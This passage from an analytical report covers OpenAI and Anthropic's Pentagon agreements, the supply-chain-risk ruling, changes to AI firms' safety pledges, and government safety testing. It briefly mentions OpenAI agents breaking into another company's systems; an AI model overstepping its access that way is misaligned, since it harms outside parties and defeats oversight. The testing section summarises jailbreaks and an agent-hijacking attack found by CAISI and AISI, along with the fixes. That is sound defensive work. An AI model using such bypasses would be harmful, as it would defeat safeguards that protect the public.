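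### Objections from staff and customers

Besides the February letter against Pentagon pressure, employees of OpenAI and Google filed a brief, in their personal capacities, supporting Anthropic in its appeal (*Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, D.C. Circuit, 2026, opening pages). Anthropic, a competitor, had refused terms that their own employers accepted. OpenAI itself told the government that Anthropic should not be designated a supply chain risk, so the employees who supported Anthropic did not necessarily oppose OpenAI's agreement.

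Some customers also objected to the deal. Harris and Cho mention reports that people uninstalled ChatGPT because of it, and on 28 February Claude became the most popular free app in Apple's US App Store. A developer that works with the Pentagon can therefore lose some civilian business, although the report to Congress gives no figure for OpenAI's losses.

OpenAI responded mainly with the amended surveillance clause and, four months later, the principles. To prepare them, it held listening sessions across the company and involved employees from research, safety, policy and government partnerships. It also brought in David Kris, a national security expert, to run the process and give his independent judgment. OpenAI promises to tell its employees what it learns from applying the principles, as far as its legal and security duties allow.

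### Evidence that the checks work

OpenAI has published three documents on its national security work since the contract changes of 2 March. None of them reports how many requests OpenAI's classifiers have flagged or blocked, describes a violation, or gives the result of an audit. Outsiders therefore have no public results they can use to test OpenAI's claim that it can verify compliance. This does not show that the checks have failed, and secrecy rules might prevent the company from publishing the results.

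The released contract papers do not help much, because the government blacked out the whole section on system oversight. Public databases of federal spending are little better. Poulson explains that the Pentagon often buys AI through "other transaction" agreements, which are exempt from disclosure on the government's spending website.

The papers also raise a question about OpenAI's denial that it agreed to "minimal refusal rates". The Intercept obtained a separate document, signed by OpenAI and the government on 6 February, indicating that OpenAI agreed that day to an expanded version of the contract. The copy of that version released to the outlet contains the phrase. OpenAI may well have signed a later text with the same version number, but the public record does not show whether it did.

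OpenAI also now describes a smaller role for itself. In February it claimed it could independently verify that nobody crossed its red lines. In July it accepted that its visibility "may appropriately be limited" in highly sensitive settings. It wrote that government officials should oversee high-risk uses, with audit logs, misuse classifiers or similar tools added where the risk justifies them.

In August, OpenAI's *Strengthening democratic oversight in national security* (2026) stated that the company "does not perform an oversight role over the government, nor should it". OpenAI offered public oversight bodies $5 million in training, technical support and credits, and planned tools that would let their reviewers examine the inputs, outputs and actions behind an AI-assisted decision. The participating institutions will control the evidence and findings, and only authorised officials will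 see them.

These statements can be consistent. A company can check whether a customer keeps to a contract without supervising the government as a whole. Inspectors with legal powers could also learn things that no supplier can, such as who read a target list before a strike. But OpenAI will not learn from the August programme whether the Pentagon has broken its terms, because it will not receive the findings.

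### Could OpenAI become a supply chain risk?

OpenAI's control over its safety stack might expose it to the treatment that Anthropic received. This is an inference from the D.C. Circuit's reasoning, since the court ruled only on Anthropic. In an April order, the court asked the parties whether Anthropic could affect its models before or after delivering them. It later ruled against Anthropic without finding that the company could change a deployed model. OpenAI says it runs and updates classifiers on a system already in use, so it appears to have more influence after deployment than Anthropic had.

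OpenAI also openly builds in restrictions to prevent certain tasks, a practice the majority counted against Anthropic. Huamani (2026), in *Federal court says Pentagon can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*, reports that the majority cited Anthropic's admission that it "encodes restrictions into Claude" for this purpose. According to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation*, the government might now use the law against other American companies whose restrictions conflict with its operational needs. The trade association CCIA likewise warns of more uncertainty for contractors in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026).

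OpenAI has one defence that Anthropic lacked. If its contract gives it full discretion over the safety stack, the Pentagon accepted the filters when it signed. Altman also said the department wanted technical safeguards. But the majority was concerned about functions that the Pentagon considers "contractually authorized and necessary", and OpenAI's contract authorises all lawful purposes. A classifier that blocks a lawful task could therefore be blocking something the contract permits.

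The Pentagon does not have to use this power, and a court would still ask whether its concern was reasonable. The ruling matters for OpenAI mainly because the company would now risk losing its other defence business, as well as this contract, if it used its filters to stop a lawful use that officials wanted.

### The other classified agreements

By 1 May 2026, OpenAI was one of eight companies with agreements for the Pentagon's classified networks. A department announcement, reposted on Campfyre, lists the others as SpaceX, Google, Nvidia, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle. Harris and Cho list xAI, which makes the Grok models, instead of SpaceX. The agreements allow "lawful operational use" on networks at Impact Levels 6 and 7, the department's labels for systems that hold classified information.

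Amazon, Microsoft and Oracle run cloud platforms, which may hold records of how other companies' models are used, while Nvidia is best known for its chips.

More is known about the terms for OpenAI and Google than about those for the other six. The table compares the OpenAI and Google terms with those under which the Pentagon used Claude before the dispute.

| | OpenAI | Google | Anthropic, before its exclusion |
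|---|---|---|---|
| Permitted uses | All lawful purposes, subject to the published clauses | Any lawful government purpose | Whatever Anthropic's usage policy allowed |
| Surveillance | No intentional domestic surveillance of Americans | "Should not be used for" domestic mass surveillance without appropriate human oversight | No mass surveillance of Americans |
| Autonomous weapons | Forbidden where existing rules require human control | "Should not be used for" them without appropriate human oversight | No lethal autonomous warfare |
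| Filters | OpenAI controls them, by its own account | Google adjusts them at the government's request | Anthropic's monitor could not block requests |
| Where the terms come from | Excerpts published by OpenAI | Press reports | Court findings |

OpenAI's claim to have more guardrails than Anthropic had is plausible when it comes to enforcement, because OpenAI has better means of enforcing its limits. But its limit on weapons is weaker. Anthropic's policy banned lethal autonomous warfare even where the Pentagon's rules would allow it, and OpenAI's published clause does not.

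OpenAI also asked the Pentagon to offer the same terms to every AI company. Two months later, Google reportedly accepted terms that gave it less control over its filters than OpenAI had. Either the Pentagon did not offer Google the same terms or Google did not insist on them. Because the contracts are secret, it is impossible to tell which.

### Who may set the limits

The rules on who may limit military use come largely from the executive branch and favour the customer. OpenAI's contract follows Hegseth's January order on "any lawful use", but OpenAI's control of the safety stack is harder to reconcile with the White House's June memorandum, which requires a company to get government approval before it materially modifies a system that military staff depend on.

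A classifier that starts to block a new kind of request could count as a material modification. OpenAI might then need approval for updates it says are its own decision. The company published its principles a month after the memorandum and applied them to its existing Pentagon work, but did not explain how its control of the safety stack fits the new rule. The memorandum leaves room for a compromise in which the government approves a set of filters in advance and lets OpenAI maintain them.

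Steptoe explains that the appeals court let the Pentagon exclude a supplier that refuses a contract term. Under that reasoning, the department can still accept a supplier's limits if it wants the product enough. A later defence secretary or president could also withdraw the January order and the June memorandum, but only Congress can change a statute.

OpenAI agrees with much of the democratic-accountability argument. It writes that accountable democratic institutions should decide how governments use AI, not "a small group of private actors". It also says it supports legislation on domestic surveillance, autonomous weapons and other high-risk military uses, but its July statement names no bill. In late November, Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026) still listed as an open question which military uses the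 company wants Congress to address. All eight agreements allow only lawful use, so a statute banning one of these uses would prohibit it under all of them, whatever limits each supplier had negotiated.

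## Changes to AI companies' safety commitments, 2024 to 2026

Where no law applies, the limits on military AI are mostly rules that developers wrote and can change. Between January 2024 and February 2025, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google each relaxed a rule against military or intelligence work. In February 2026, Anthropic also dropped a promise to pause work on more powerful models if its safety measures fell behind.

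The Intercept has linked the companies' retreat from their military bans to the size of the Pentagon's budget. The dates and wording of the changes support part of that explanation, but competition between developers explains some of the changes at least as well.

### What the companies changed

| Date | Company | Before | After | Nearest defence work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January 2024 | OpenAI | No "military and warfare" uses and no weapons development | No use of its services to harm people, for example with weapons | Cybersecurity work with a Pentagon research agency, already under way |
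| June 2024 | Anthropic | The general usage policy, with no exceptions for governments | Selected agencies may use Claude for lawful foreign intelligence analysis | Supply through Palantir, by November 2024 |
| November 2024 | Meta | No military, warfare or espionage uses of its Llama models | The same ban, with an exception for US national security agencies and their contractors | Work with defence contractors, announced at the same time |
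| February 2025 | Google | No weapons meant mainly to injure people, and no surveillance that violates international norms | Human oversight and respect for widely accepted principles of international law | Pentagon contract, July 2025 |
| February 2026 | Anthropic | A pause if safety measures could not keep up with more powerful models | No pause if the company lacks a significant lead over competitors | The Pentagon's ultimatum, on the same day |

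OpenAI said it changed its policy because it wanted a shorter one with principles that people could easily remember and apply, and because it thought some national security uses fitted its mission. Its example was a project with DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, to protect open-source software. The first reason explains why OpenAI rewrote the policy, but it doesn't explain well why OpenAI deleted the military ban, which was already short and clear. The second reason is more convincing, because a ban on military use would obviously conflict with working with DARPA.

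Anthropic described its change, announced in June 2024, as contractual exceptions for carefully chosen agencies. The exceptions covered tasks such as detecting foreign influence campaigns and warning of possible military action, but the bans on weapons design, disinformation and malicious cyber operations stayed in place. In a February 2026 statement, Anthropic wrote that it had "supported American warfighters since June 2024", while Judge Lin's March ruling dated the first defence and intelligence use to November 2024. Whichever date is right, Anthropic seems to have made the exceptions so that it could supply these customers.

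Meta's licence for its Llama models banned military use, but Meta could hardly enforce the ban because it publishes the models' weights. Days before Meta changed the rule, Reuters reported that researchers linked to the Chinese military had adapted a Llama model for military use. Meta then opened Llama to American defence agencies and to contractors including Lockheed Martin and Palantir, arguing that the United States and its allies would benefit if American open models became the world standard. The ban had held back American contractors, who obey licences, without stopping the Chinese researchers. Meta's reasoning is therefore sensible on its own terms, but the case also shows that a usage policy gives a developer little control over a model once it has published the weights.

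James Manyika, a senior vice president at Google, and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, explained the change by writing that countries were competing for leadership in AI in a more complex world and that democracies should lead. They did not mention a contract. Their argument could justify working with the American military, but it does not explain why Google needed to give up its promise on surveillance, since a democracy can lead in AI without breaking international norms.

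### Whether defence contracts caused the changes

In three of the four cases, the company changed its commitments before its main defence business began. OpenAI deleted its ban about 17 months before the Pentagon announced the company's $200 million contract in June 2025. Anthropic made its exceptions about a year before its own contract, and Google dropped its pledges five months before its own. Critics who expect a military customer to weaken a supplier's limits would predict that the contract came first.

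The order of events fits a simpler commercial explanation, in which companies removed rules that would have kept them out of a market they hoped to enter. This is still evidence against treating a published pledge as a firm limit. But it means we can learn little from the first round of changes about what happens to a developer's limits after it starts supplying an armed force.

Other causes could have produced the same sequence. All four companies were worried about Chinese competition, and each change made the next easier, because a company that relaxed its rules after its rivals had done so faced less criticism. Google acted two weeks after a new administration took office in Washington, but it had already been moving back towards defence work, which its employees complained about in 2024. No public document shows that a Pentagon official asked OpenAI, Meta or Google to make these particular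 changes.

In talks that began in the autumn of 2025, Anthropic gave up most of its usage restrictions at the Pentagon's demand, which is direct evidence of pressure from a customer. By then it had supplied defence agencies for about a year.

Anthropic's terms had already loosened. In June 2024, the company allowed foreign intelligence analysis but kept its ban on malicious cyber operations. By January 2026, its terms for the Pentagon's platform partners permitted offensive cyber operations. "Malicious" may never have covered lawful military hacking, so the difference could be smaller than it looks. Even so, in about a year and a half Anthropic went from permitting a short list of intelligence uses to offering terms with only two prohibitions. This is the best evidence in the record for the critics' view that limits weaken as military work continues.

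### The pledge to pause

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy is its commitment on what to do when a new model might be dangerous, for example by helping someone build a biological weapon. Under the first version, from 2023, Anthropic would pause the training of more powerful models if it could not put the necessary safety measures in place in time. Version 3.0 took effect on 24 February 2026. Semafor reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The new version relies more on published safety plans and risk reports.

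On the same day, Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept "all lawful uses". Readers might conclude from the timing that military pressure led the company to give up its main safety promise, and some circumstantial evidence supports this. The two sides had been negotiating for months, so Anthropic could have felt pressure before the ultimatum, and it might have wanted to look less rigid during a dispute with the government.

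The evidence counts against a link between Anthropic's policy change and Hegseth's demand. The pledge to pause restricted Anthropic's own research and development, while Hegseth wanted fewer restrictions on how the Pentagon used Claude, so dropping the pledge gave him nothing he had asked for. Two days later Anthropic refused his demand, which would have been odd if it had just rewritten a different policy to please him. Anthropic is also unlikely to have drafted and approved a full rewrite of the policy in response to a meeting held the same day.

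Competition explains the change better. The new condition refers directly to competitors, and Anthropic used similar reasoning eight months later when it prepared to go public. According to the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the company will let outside evaluators work inside it but will not slow the development of frontier models unless the whole industry does. It also claims that it will lose to rivals unless its AI systems help build their successors. Mowshowitz is not a neutral reader, since he thinks Anthropic plays down both the danger and its willingness to pay for safety. However, a company that says it must keep up with its rivals has an obvious reason to drop a promise to stop, whether or not it has military customers.

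Defence work could still have contributed indirectly to these changes, because military contracts are part of the business that rival AI companies compete for. However, Anthropic's revenue figures show that they are a small part of it.

Anthropic can still delay a model without a binding pledge. The Indian Express' *What Anthropic's IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* (2026) reports that the company disclosed in its prospectus that it had delayed training a powerful new model over security concerns. But outsiders can no longer point to a rule that required the delay, and they cannot predict whether Anthropic would do the same if a rival were ahead.

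The five changes should therefore not be counted as one retreat, because how strictly a company limits military use doesn't determine how carefully it develops and tests new models. A company that forbids every military use can still race to build dangerous models.

The Pentagon wanted fewer restrictions on how AI could be used, but in June 2026 the US Commerce Department imposed worldwide export restrictions on two of Anthropic's newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. According to Mint's *Anthropic warns government views of its AI could affect business*, Anthropic had to disable both models for all customers until the department lifted the restrictions.

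### How much money was at stake

Anthropic's Pentagon agreement was worth at most about $100 million a year. That maximum was about 0.7% of the company's annualised revenue in February 2026, which Particle News puts at roughly $14 billion. Some months later, when Anthropic filed confidentially for a stock market listing, its annualised revenue had reached $47 billion, and $100 million was about 0.2% of it.

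Anthropic told investors that contracts with government agencies bring in less than 1% of its annual revenue, Mint reports. That figure may understate its military business, because contractors and cloud platforms also buy Claude services and pass them on to the government. The percentage may have been higher before agencies stopped using the company's products.

The threatened penalties were much larger. Anthropic told the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California that, if it could do no business with federal agencies or defence contractors, it expected to lose between 50 and 100 per cent of its revenue from defence contractors and other Pentagon-linked clients. It also expected to lose "multiple billions of dollars" of its total revenue for 2026. Even a loss of $2 billion would be 20 times what the Pentagon agreement could bring in each year, and about 14 per cent of the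 February revenue figure.

Anthropic gave its customers a milder account of the harm. On 5 March, four days before the company sued, Amodei (2026) wrote that the designation left the "vast majority" of them unaffected. That statement and the company's estimate in court can both be accurate. Amodei was describing the formal letter, which in his view covered only the use of Claude in Pentagon contracts, while the court estimate assumed that the much wider boycott would also stand. But neither is a disinterested measure of the harm, because Anthropic wanted to reassure its customers and to persuade a judge that it needed urgent help.

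The worst case has not happened. The wider boycott lasted about four weeks before Judge Lin blocked it on 26 March. Anthropic earned $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026, compared with about $1.2 billion a year earlier, and Mowshowitz puts the third quarter alone at $16.8 billion. He considers that quarter's growth disappointing, but blames stronger rival models, customers' dislike of some of Anthropic's own models, and problems with data retention. Anthropic might have earned more without the dispute, but outsiders cannot tell how much more.

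Anthropic has certainly lost some business. In June the Pentagon announced that it had moved at least two-thirds of its AI workflows off Anthropic's models and would no longer depend on a single provider (Fortune, 2026). Anthropic acknowledges in its prospectus that keeping its limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons has cost it revenue, according to Freedom Bunker's *Anthropic's Founders Slipped A Chilling Warning Into Their IPO Letter* (2026). The article, on a website that reposts political and financial commentary, gives no amount.

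The prospectus also warns investors that Anthropic "may experience material revenue losses or business disruptions" because of the government's actions. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, reports that the company expects the dispute could damage its reputation however the lawsuits end. Customers might delay purchases, decide not to buy, or ask for extra protection in their contracts. Companies list such risks partly to protect themselves from later lawsuits by shareholders, so the warnings are poor evidence of how likely the losses are. They do show where Anthropic thinks it is vulnerable, mostly among commercial customers.

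By these figures, Anthropic could have given up the Pentagon contract with little effect on its revenue. The financial pressure came instead from the government's power to deter or bar other customers, which it can use even against a company that sells it very little. Staying out of military work might not protect a developer, since the Commerce Department's restrictions in June applied to models that Anthropic sold around the world.

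### Pressure from investors

Shareholders could press a company to give up limits that reduce its sales. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California noted that investors contacted Anthropic with concerns after the February announcements. The company's stock market listing in November is a rough measure of how much those concerns mattered.

Anthropic sold its shares for $83 each, above its planned range of $70 to $78. Together with private sales to other companies, the offering raised more than $107 billion and valued Anthropic at around $1.5 trillion, according to WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026). By then the D.C. Circuit had upheld the Pentagon's designation, and the prospectus had described the dispute at length. Buyers apparently thought the dispute mattered little compared with the company's growth.

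The next day, Emil Michael told CNBC that Anthropic was "definitely" still a supply chain risk. Freedom Bunker's *"Definitely" A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) connects the interview with a fall in the share price from a close of $97.17 to around $87.63 before trading opened. The connection is doubtful because the shares had already dropped from a high of $115.10 during their first day, and technology shares generally had been falling since early October.

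Investors also have little formal power over the company's policies. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) states that a special share gives the seven founders 50.1% of the votes on most shareholder matters. A trust whose members have no financial stake in the company elects a majority of the board. As a public benefit corporation, Anthropic must balance shareholders' profits against the interests of people its conduct affects and its stated purpose of developing AI responsibly. Public shareholders can vote, but they cannot outvote the founders on most matters. The Los Angeles Times column *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity* (2026) goes further, concluding that they will have no voice in running the company.

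Founders' voting control protects a limit only as long as the founders want to keep it. Mark Zuckerberg controls most of the votes at Meta, and Meta still opened its models to military users. Voting control also doesn't remove the need for money. The Indian Express cites a New York Times tally of up to $807 billion in agreements for computing power, chips and data centres over the coming decade, some of them conditional. Mowshowitz puts Anthropic's cash on hand at $131 billion. If its growth slowed, the company would have to raise more money, and new investors could ask it to settle with the government first.

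The companies that were due to buy shares privately included Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, which have all agreed to supply the Pentagon's classified networks for lawful use. Anthropic's strategic partners mostly hold non-voting shares, so any influence would come through their business with the company. There is no public evidence that they have tried to change its limits.

### The two limits Anthropic kept

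Anthropic's refusal is the clearest evidence that suppliers do not always give way. On the day of the designation, it wrote that "no amount of intimidation or punishment" would change its position on domestic mass surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. Eight months later, it still listed both limits in its prospectus, although a settlement would have removed an awkward warning to investors.

The prospectus describes the surveillance limit more broadly than the Pentagon's terms did. According to Freedom Bunker, the company's usage policy bars "mass surveillance, including mass domestic surveillance", while the terms for military users protected only Americans. The prospectus may be describing the general policy for all customers, in which case foreigners have less protection when the customer is the Pentagon.

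Michael disputes that there were only two limits. In the CNBC interview he claimed that Anthropic's terms also forbid using its software for "battlefield management applications" and "weapons development". This is hard to reconcile with the court's finding that Anthropic had agreed to drop all but two restrictions for the Pentagon. He may have meant the terms for weapons manufacturers that buy Claude as ordinary commercial customers. In 2024 Anthropic's general policy banned designing weapons, and the Pentagon wanted "all lawful uses" to cover its contractors as well. If he meant those terms, he has identified a real restriction on the defence industry, but he has not shown that Anthropic insisted on it in the negotiations.

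The refusal harmed Anthropic, but the company was unusually well placed to withstand the consequences. Its military revenue was very small, its other sales were growing very quickly, and its founders could not be outvoted.

Anthropic gave up most of the restrictions on its list before the public heard about the negotiations, and kept the two for which it had both a practical and a moral argument. This left it with a position that was easy to explain and that many people outside the company already shared.

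## Safety work done jointly with government security agencies

Government agencies also test AI models and help developers improve their safeguards. Some of this work has led to specific fixes, so it is the best evidence that working with security agencies makes AI safer. It is weaker evidence that supplying armed forces does so, because a military customer needs the model to work and, unlike a tester, is not trying to make it fail. Developers can also let an agency test a model without selling it for military use.

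### A classifier for questions about nuclear weapons

The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the US Department of Energy responsible for the country's nuclear weapons, began testing Claude in April 2024. According to Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024), NNSA staff tried to find out whether people could use the model to help develop weapons. The staff worked in a top secret environment, which Anthropic believed was a first for a frontier model.

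Anthropic needed the NNSA's help because much of the relevant knowledge is secret. An engineer without access to it may not be able to tell whether an answer about metalworking comes from a textbook or would help someone build a bomb. After a year of testing, the NNSA gave the company a list of signs that distinguish worrying conversations from ordinary ones about nuclear energy, medicine or policy. The agency prepared the list at a classification level that let Anthropic's staff use it to build a classifier.

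Anthropic and the NNSA then had to test the classifier without exchanging secrets or users' conversations. Anthropic used example prompts from the NNSA to generate more than 300 artificial ones, according to FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk*. The NNSA checked the classifier's labels against the correct ones, Anthropic improved the classifier, and they repeated the process.

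In August 2025 Anthropic announced that the classifier had caught 94.8% of the harmful prompts and wrongly flagged none of the harmless ones. Overall, 96.2% of its labels were correct. These figures imply that about three-quarters of the prompts were harmful, so a set of 300 would have contained only about 80 harmless ones. A classifier that wrongly flags 2% of harmless conversations would have about a one in five chance of making no mistakes on 80 of them, so the result doesn't rule out an error rate of that size. Anthropic also doesn't say whether it used new prompts for the final test, after refining the classifier on the NNSA's feedback.

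When Anthropic ran the classifier on a share of real Claude conversations, it raised false alarms, including on some discussions of news from the Middle East. A second tool, which reviews several flagged conversations together, correctly identified these discussions as harmless. The classifier also caught Anthropic's own testers, who were sending deliberately suspicious prompts and did not know it was running. This was a useful blind test, but the testers were only imitating attackers. Anthropic gives no detection or false-alarm rates for real traffic and describes no case in which the classifier caught someone trying to build a weapon.

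Anthropic promised to share its approach with the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, so that other developers could build similar classifiers with the NNSA. The forum's page on its nuclear work, *AI-Nuclear Workstream*, lists no company that has done so. The forum publishes little about this work because details could help attackers, so a developer may have adopted the approach quietly. In a research update, the forum also described uncertainty about which nuclear safeguards developers should build and deploy.

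### Tests of models and their safeguards

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) do most of the publicly documented testing. Both are civilian government bodies that rely on voluntary agreements with developers. CAISI announced agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI in August 2024 and later renegotiated them to reflect the Trump administration's priorities, according to MeriTalk. In May 2026, CAISI added agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*.

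The most detailed public accounts of repairs are OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI to build more secure AI systems* (2025) and Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), published on the same day in September 2025. Several of the findings were universal jailbreaks, techniques that get past a model's safeguards across many kinds of forbidden requests.

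| Testers | System | What they found | What the developer changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI | ChatGPT Agent | A way to take control of the computer the agent was using | OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day |
| UK AISI | Biological safeguards of ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5 | Universal jailbreaks, and settings that let harmful material avoid moderation | OpenAI strengthened its monitoring and corrected the settings |
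| CAISI and UK AISI | Anthropic's safeguard classifiers | A false note that a human had reviewed the content could bypass detection | Anthropic patched the weakness |
| CAISI and UK AISI | Anthropic's safeguard classifiers | A universal jailbreak that encoded harmful exchanges | Anthropic redesigned the structure of its safeguards |
| CAISI and UK AISI | Anthropic's safeguard classifiers | Ciphers and swapped characters could disguise harmful requests | Anthropic improved its detection of disguised content |

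OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent operates a computer and visits websites for its user. CAISI's experts found two new security flaws in it but at first thought that OpenAI's other protections made the flaws useless to an attacker. They then combined the flaws with a hijacking attack, which tricks an agent into following an attacker's instructions. The combination worked about half the time and would have let the attacker impersonate the user on websites where the user had logged in. CAISI had early access to the product but found the flaws while testing the released version, which the public was already using.

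The British tests began in May 2025, before OpenAI released ChatGPT Agent or GPT-5. OpenAI gave AISI prototypes of its safeguards, versions of its models with some protections removed, and the reasoning of the programs that monitor for misuse. It also switched off the system that bans abusive accounts so that testers could continue. The testers sent OpenAI more than a dozen detailed reports. By the end, AISI thought the safeguards were substantially stronger, because an attacker would need sophisticated techniques and would set off many warnings while developing them.

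Both accounts come from the companies, which want credit for cooperating, and neither gives the attacks' success rate before and after the fixes. But they describe specific faults and what the developers did about them, and AISI's judgment of OpenAI's safeguards came from the team that had been trying to break them. This is stronger evidence than anything a supplier has published about its influence over military use.

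Governments can also affect how a developer releases a model. In 2026 OpenAI gave the US government a preview of GPT-5.6 and, at the government's request, first released it only to a small group of trusted partners. OpenAI kept testing during this period. In its account of the request, OpenAI doesn't mention any fault the government found or any change to the model the government asked for.

### Whether the testers are independent

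Public testing is useful to outsiders only if the testers can publish what they find. CAISI's position has weakened. *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (Associated Press, 2026) found in November that the centre had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research. The centre is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. Its annual budget is $10 million, about an eighth of its British counterpart's.

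Two former officials told the news agency that the White House had recently asked the centre's staff to report to it informally. Critics worry that political officials could alter or suppress findings, while others hope closer ties to the president will bring the centre more money and attention. In September, CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported that the administration had not published the voluntary testing framework it completed in August.

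British testers depend on American cooperation. News reports in September said the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from British testers until after a US review. AISI wrote that month that Anthropic had said no organisation outside the United States had access to its Mythos 5.1 model. By October the British institute was testing the latest generation of models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon, according to The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*. The AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, acknowledged that a country that relies on another's technology has to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

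Developers can also open their systems to private evaluators. In November, OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, which study how AI models behave. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that the evaluators can see source code, training data, monitoring systems and unfinished versions of models, depending on the study. OpenAI linked the agreements to a voluntary accord with the White House and acknowledged political pressure after its agents broke into another company's systems. Private evaluators can do much of what CAISI and AISI do, but they cannot give a developer secret nuclear knowledge.

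### The Pentagon's ethics principles and "Responsible AI"

In February 2020 the Pentagon also adopted five ethical principles for its own use of AI, which require its systems to be responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable. "Governable" means, among other things, that people can switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways. The 2023 version of Directive 3000.09, a Pentagon weapons policy, requires AI in autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons to follow these principles.

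The principles concern military use more directly than the nuclear classifier or CAISI's tests do. But the department applies them to itself, and they give suppliers no right to inspect or stop a system in use. Even if advice from industry shaped the principles, a company can advise the department without supplying it, so they would be better evidence for the value of giving advice than for the value of selling models.

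In January 2026 the Department of War (2026) issued its AI strategy, a memorandum from Hegseth that never mentions the 2020 principles. The strategy discusses "Responsible AI" in a single paragraph, which rejects "social ideology" and models with "ideological 'tuning'" that makes their answers less truthful. The paragraph also contains the "any lawful use" order and calls for tests of models' objectivity as a main criterion for buying them. It does not mention human judgment over the use of force, reliability or the ability to switch a system off.

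Hegseth ordered the Pentagon's digital and AI office to bring all existing AI policy guidance into line with the memorandum, but he did not repeal the principles. It is unclear whether officials will rewrite the principles or give them less weight.

Defense One (2026) interprets the strategy as treating responsible AI as one of the "blockers" that the department must remove. The memorandum does not say this directly, since its list of blockers is in a different passage. But the list includes testing and certification, and a new board can waive any non-statutory requirement. The ethics principles are department policy, so the board could waive requirements based on them.

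Hegseth also wrote that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". He wants the military to have the newest models within 30 days of their public release. AISI and OpenAI spent about three months working on the safeguards for GPT-5. The Pentagon could still meet its deadline safely by using results from pre-release tests, but those tests may not cover military tasks or how a model behaves inside military software.

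Five months later, in June, a White House memorandum restored some of the emphasis on testing. It requires national security AI to be reliable, robust, steerable and controllable, and defines controllability as the ability to monitor and correct a system. It also orders standard methods for testing these systems. These rules could make military AI safer, but they make the government responsible for monitoring and correction, and the memorandum also limits what a supplier may change.

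### Whether the gains required military sales

Anthropic began the nuclear work without a military customer. The NNSA started its tests two months before the company announced usage policy exceptions for intelligence agencies, and seven months before defence and intelligence agencies first used Claude. OpenAI likewise agreed to CAISI's testing about ten months before the Pentagon announced the company's $200 million contract. Google and xAI won Pentagon contracts in July 2025 but did not announce agreements with CAISI until May 2026, so military contracts did not automatically bring this kind of testing.

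An agency can be both a tester and a customer. The Department of Energy uses Claude at Lawrence Livermore, a national laboratory that designs nuclear weapons, and Anthropic describes that use and the classifier as parts of one partnership. Testing may also lead to sales, since it gives a company experience with classified networks and makes officials familiar with its model. The safety work began before the military sales, which shows that it could start without them but not that the two stayed separate.

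Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon also affected the Department of Energy. After President Trump told agencies to stop using the company's technology, an NNSA spokesperson said the department was reviewing all its contracts with Anthropic and all its uses of Claude (Salem, 2026, *Trump, Anthropic feud has potential implications for NNSA*). This gives supporters of engagement a practical argument, because a company that refuses the Pentagon may lose contact with experts elsewhere in government. But the risk came from a political decision to punish Anthropic across the government. The nuclear work itself did not require Claude to be available for every lawful military use.

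The White House's June memorandum allows waivers for companies that would otherwise lose their contracts, and these can cover testing arrangements and the sharing of information about threats. Officials could therefore stop using a company's model in operations and still work with its safety staff.

None of this work showed a developer how the military used its models. The nuclear classifier is meant to detect attempts to get weapons knowledge from Claude, and Anthropic described running it only on its own traffic. The NNSA learned about Claude's weaknesses, and Anthropic learned to recognize dangerous nuclear questions.

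Government testing could help indirectly. Methods that make a classifier for biological misuse harder to evade might also strengthen one that detects domestic surveillance. A fix to ChatGPT Agent could protect military users from hijacking if the military version shares its code.

However, AISI's confidence in OpenAI's safeguards depended partly on OpenAI seeing warnings accumulate on an attacker's account and eventually banning it. On a classified network, the company may not see those warnings, and the user may be an officer whose commanders approve of the request. Banning the officer could lead to a dispute with the customer.

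To check whether a developer would notice if the government broke its terms, testers could send realistic surveillance and targeting requests to a model on a classified network and record which ones reached the developer's staff. The June memorandum encourages government and company experts to attack AI systems in joint exercises, but mainly to protect American models from theft and copying. It does not call for tests of whether developers would notice violations.

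## Microsoft and SpaceX: suppliers that restricted a military customer

Microsoft and SpaceX have each restricted a military customer, and their cases give some idea of whether a supplier would notice a forbidden use and act on it. In September 2025 Microsoft disabled cloud and AI services for an Israeli intelligence unit after journalists reported that the unit kept recordings of Palestinians' phone calls on the company's servers. Microsoft's terms forbade the surveillance, but the company could not see it happening. SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket and satellite company, could disconnect military users directly, and it has restricted its Starlink internet service in Ukraine several times since 2022.

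### The phone calls on Microsoft's servers

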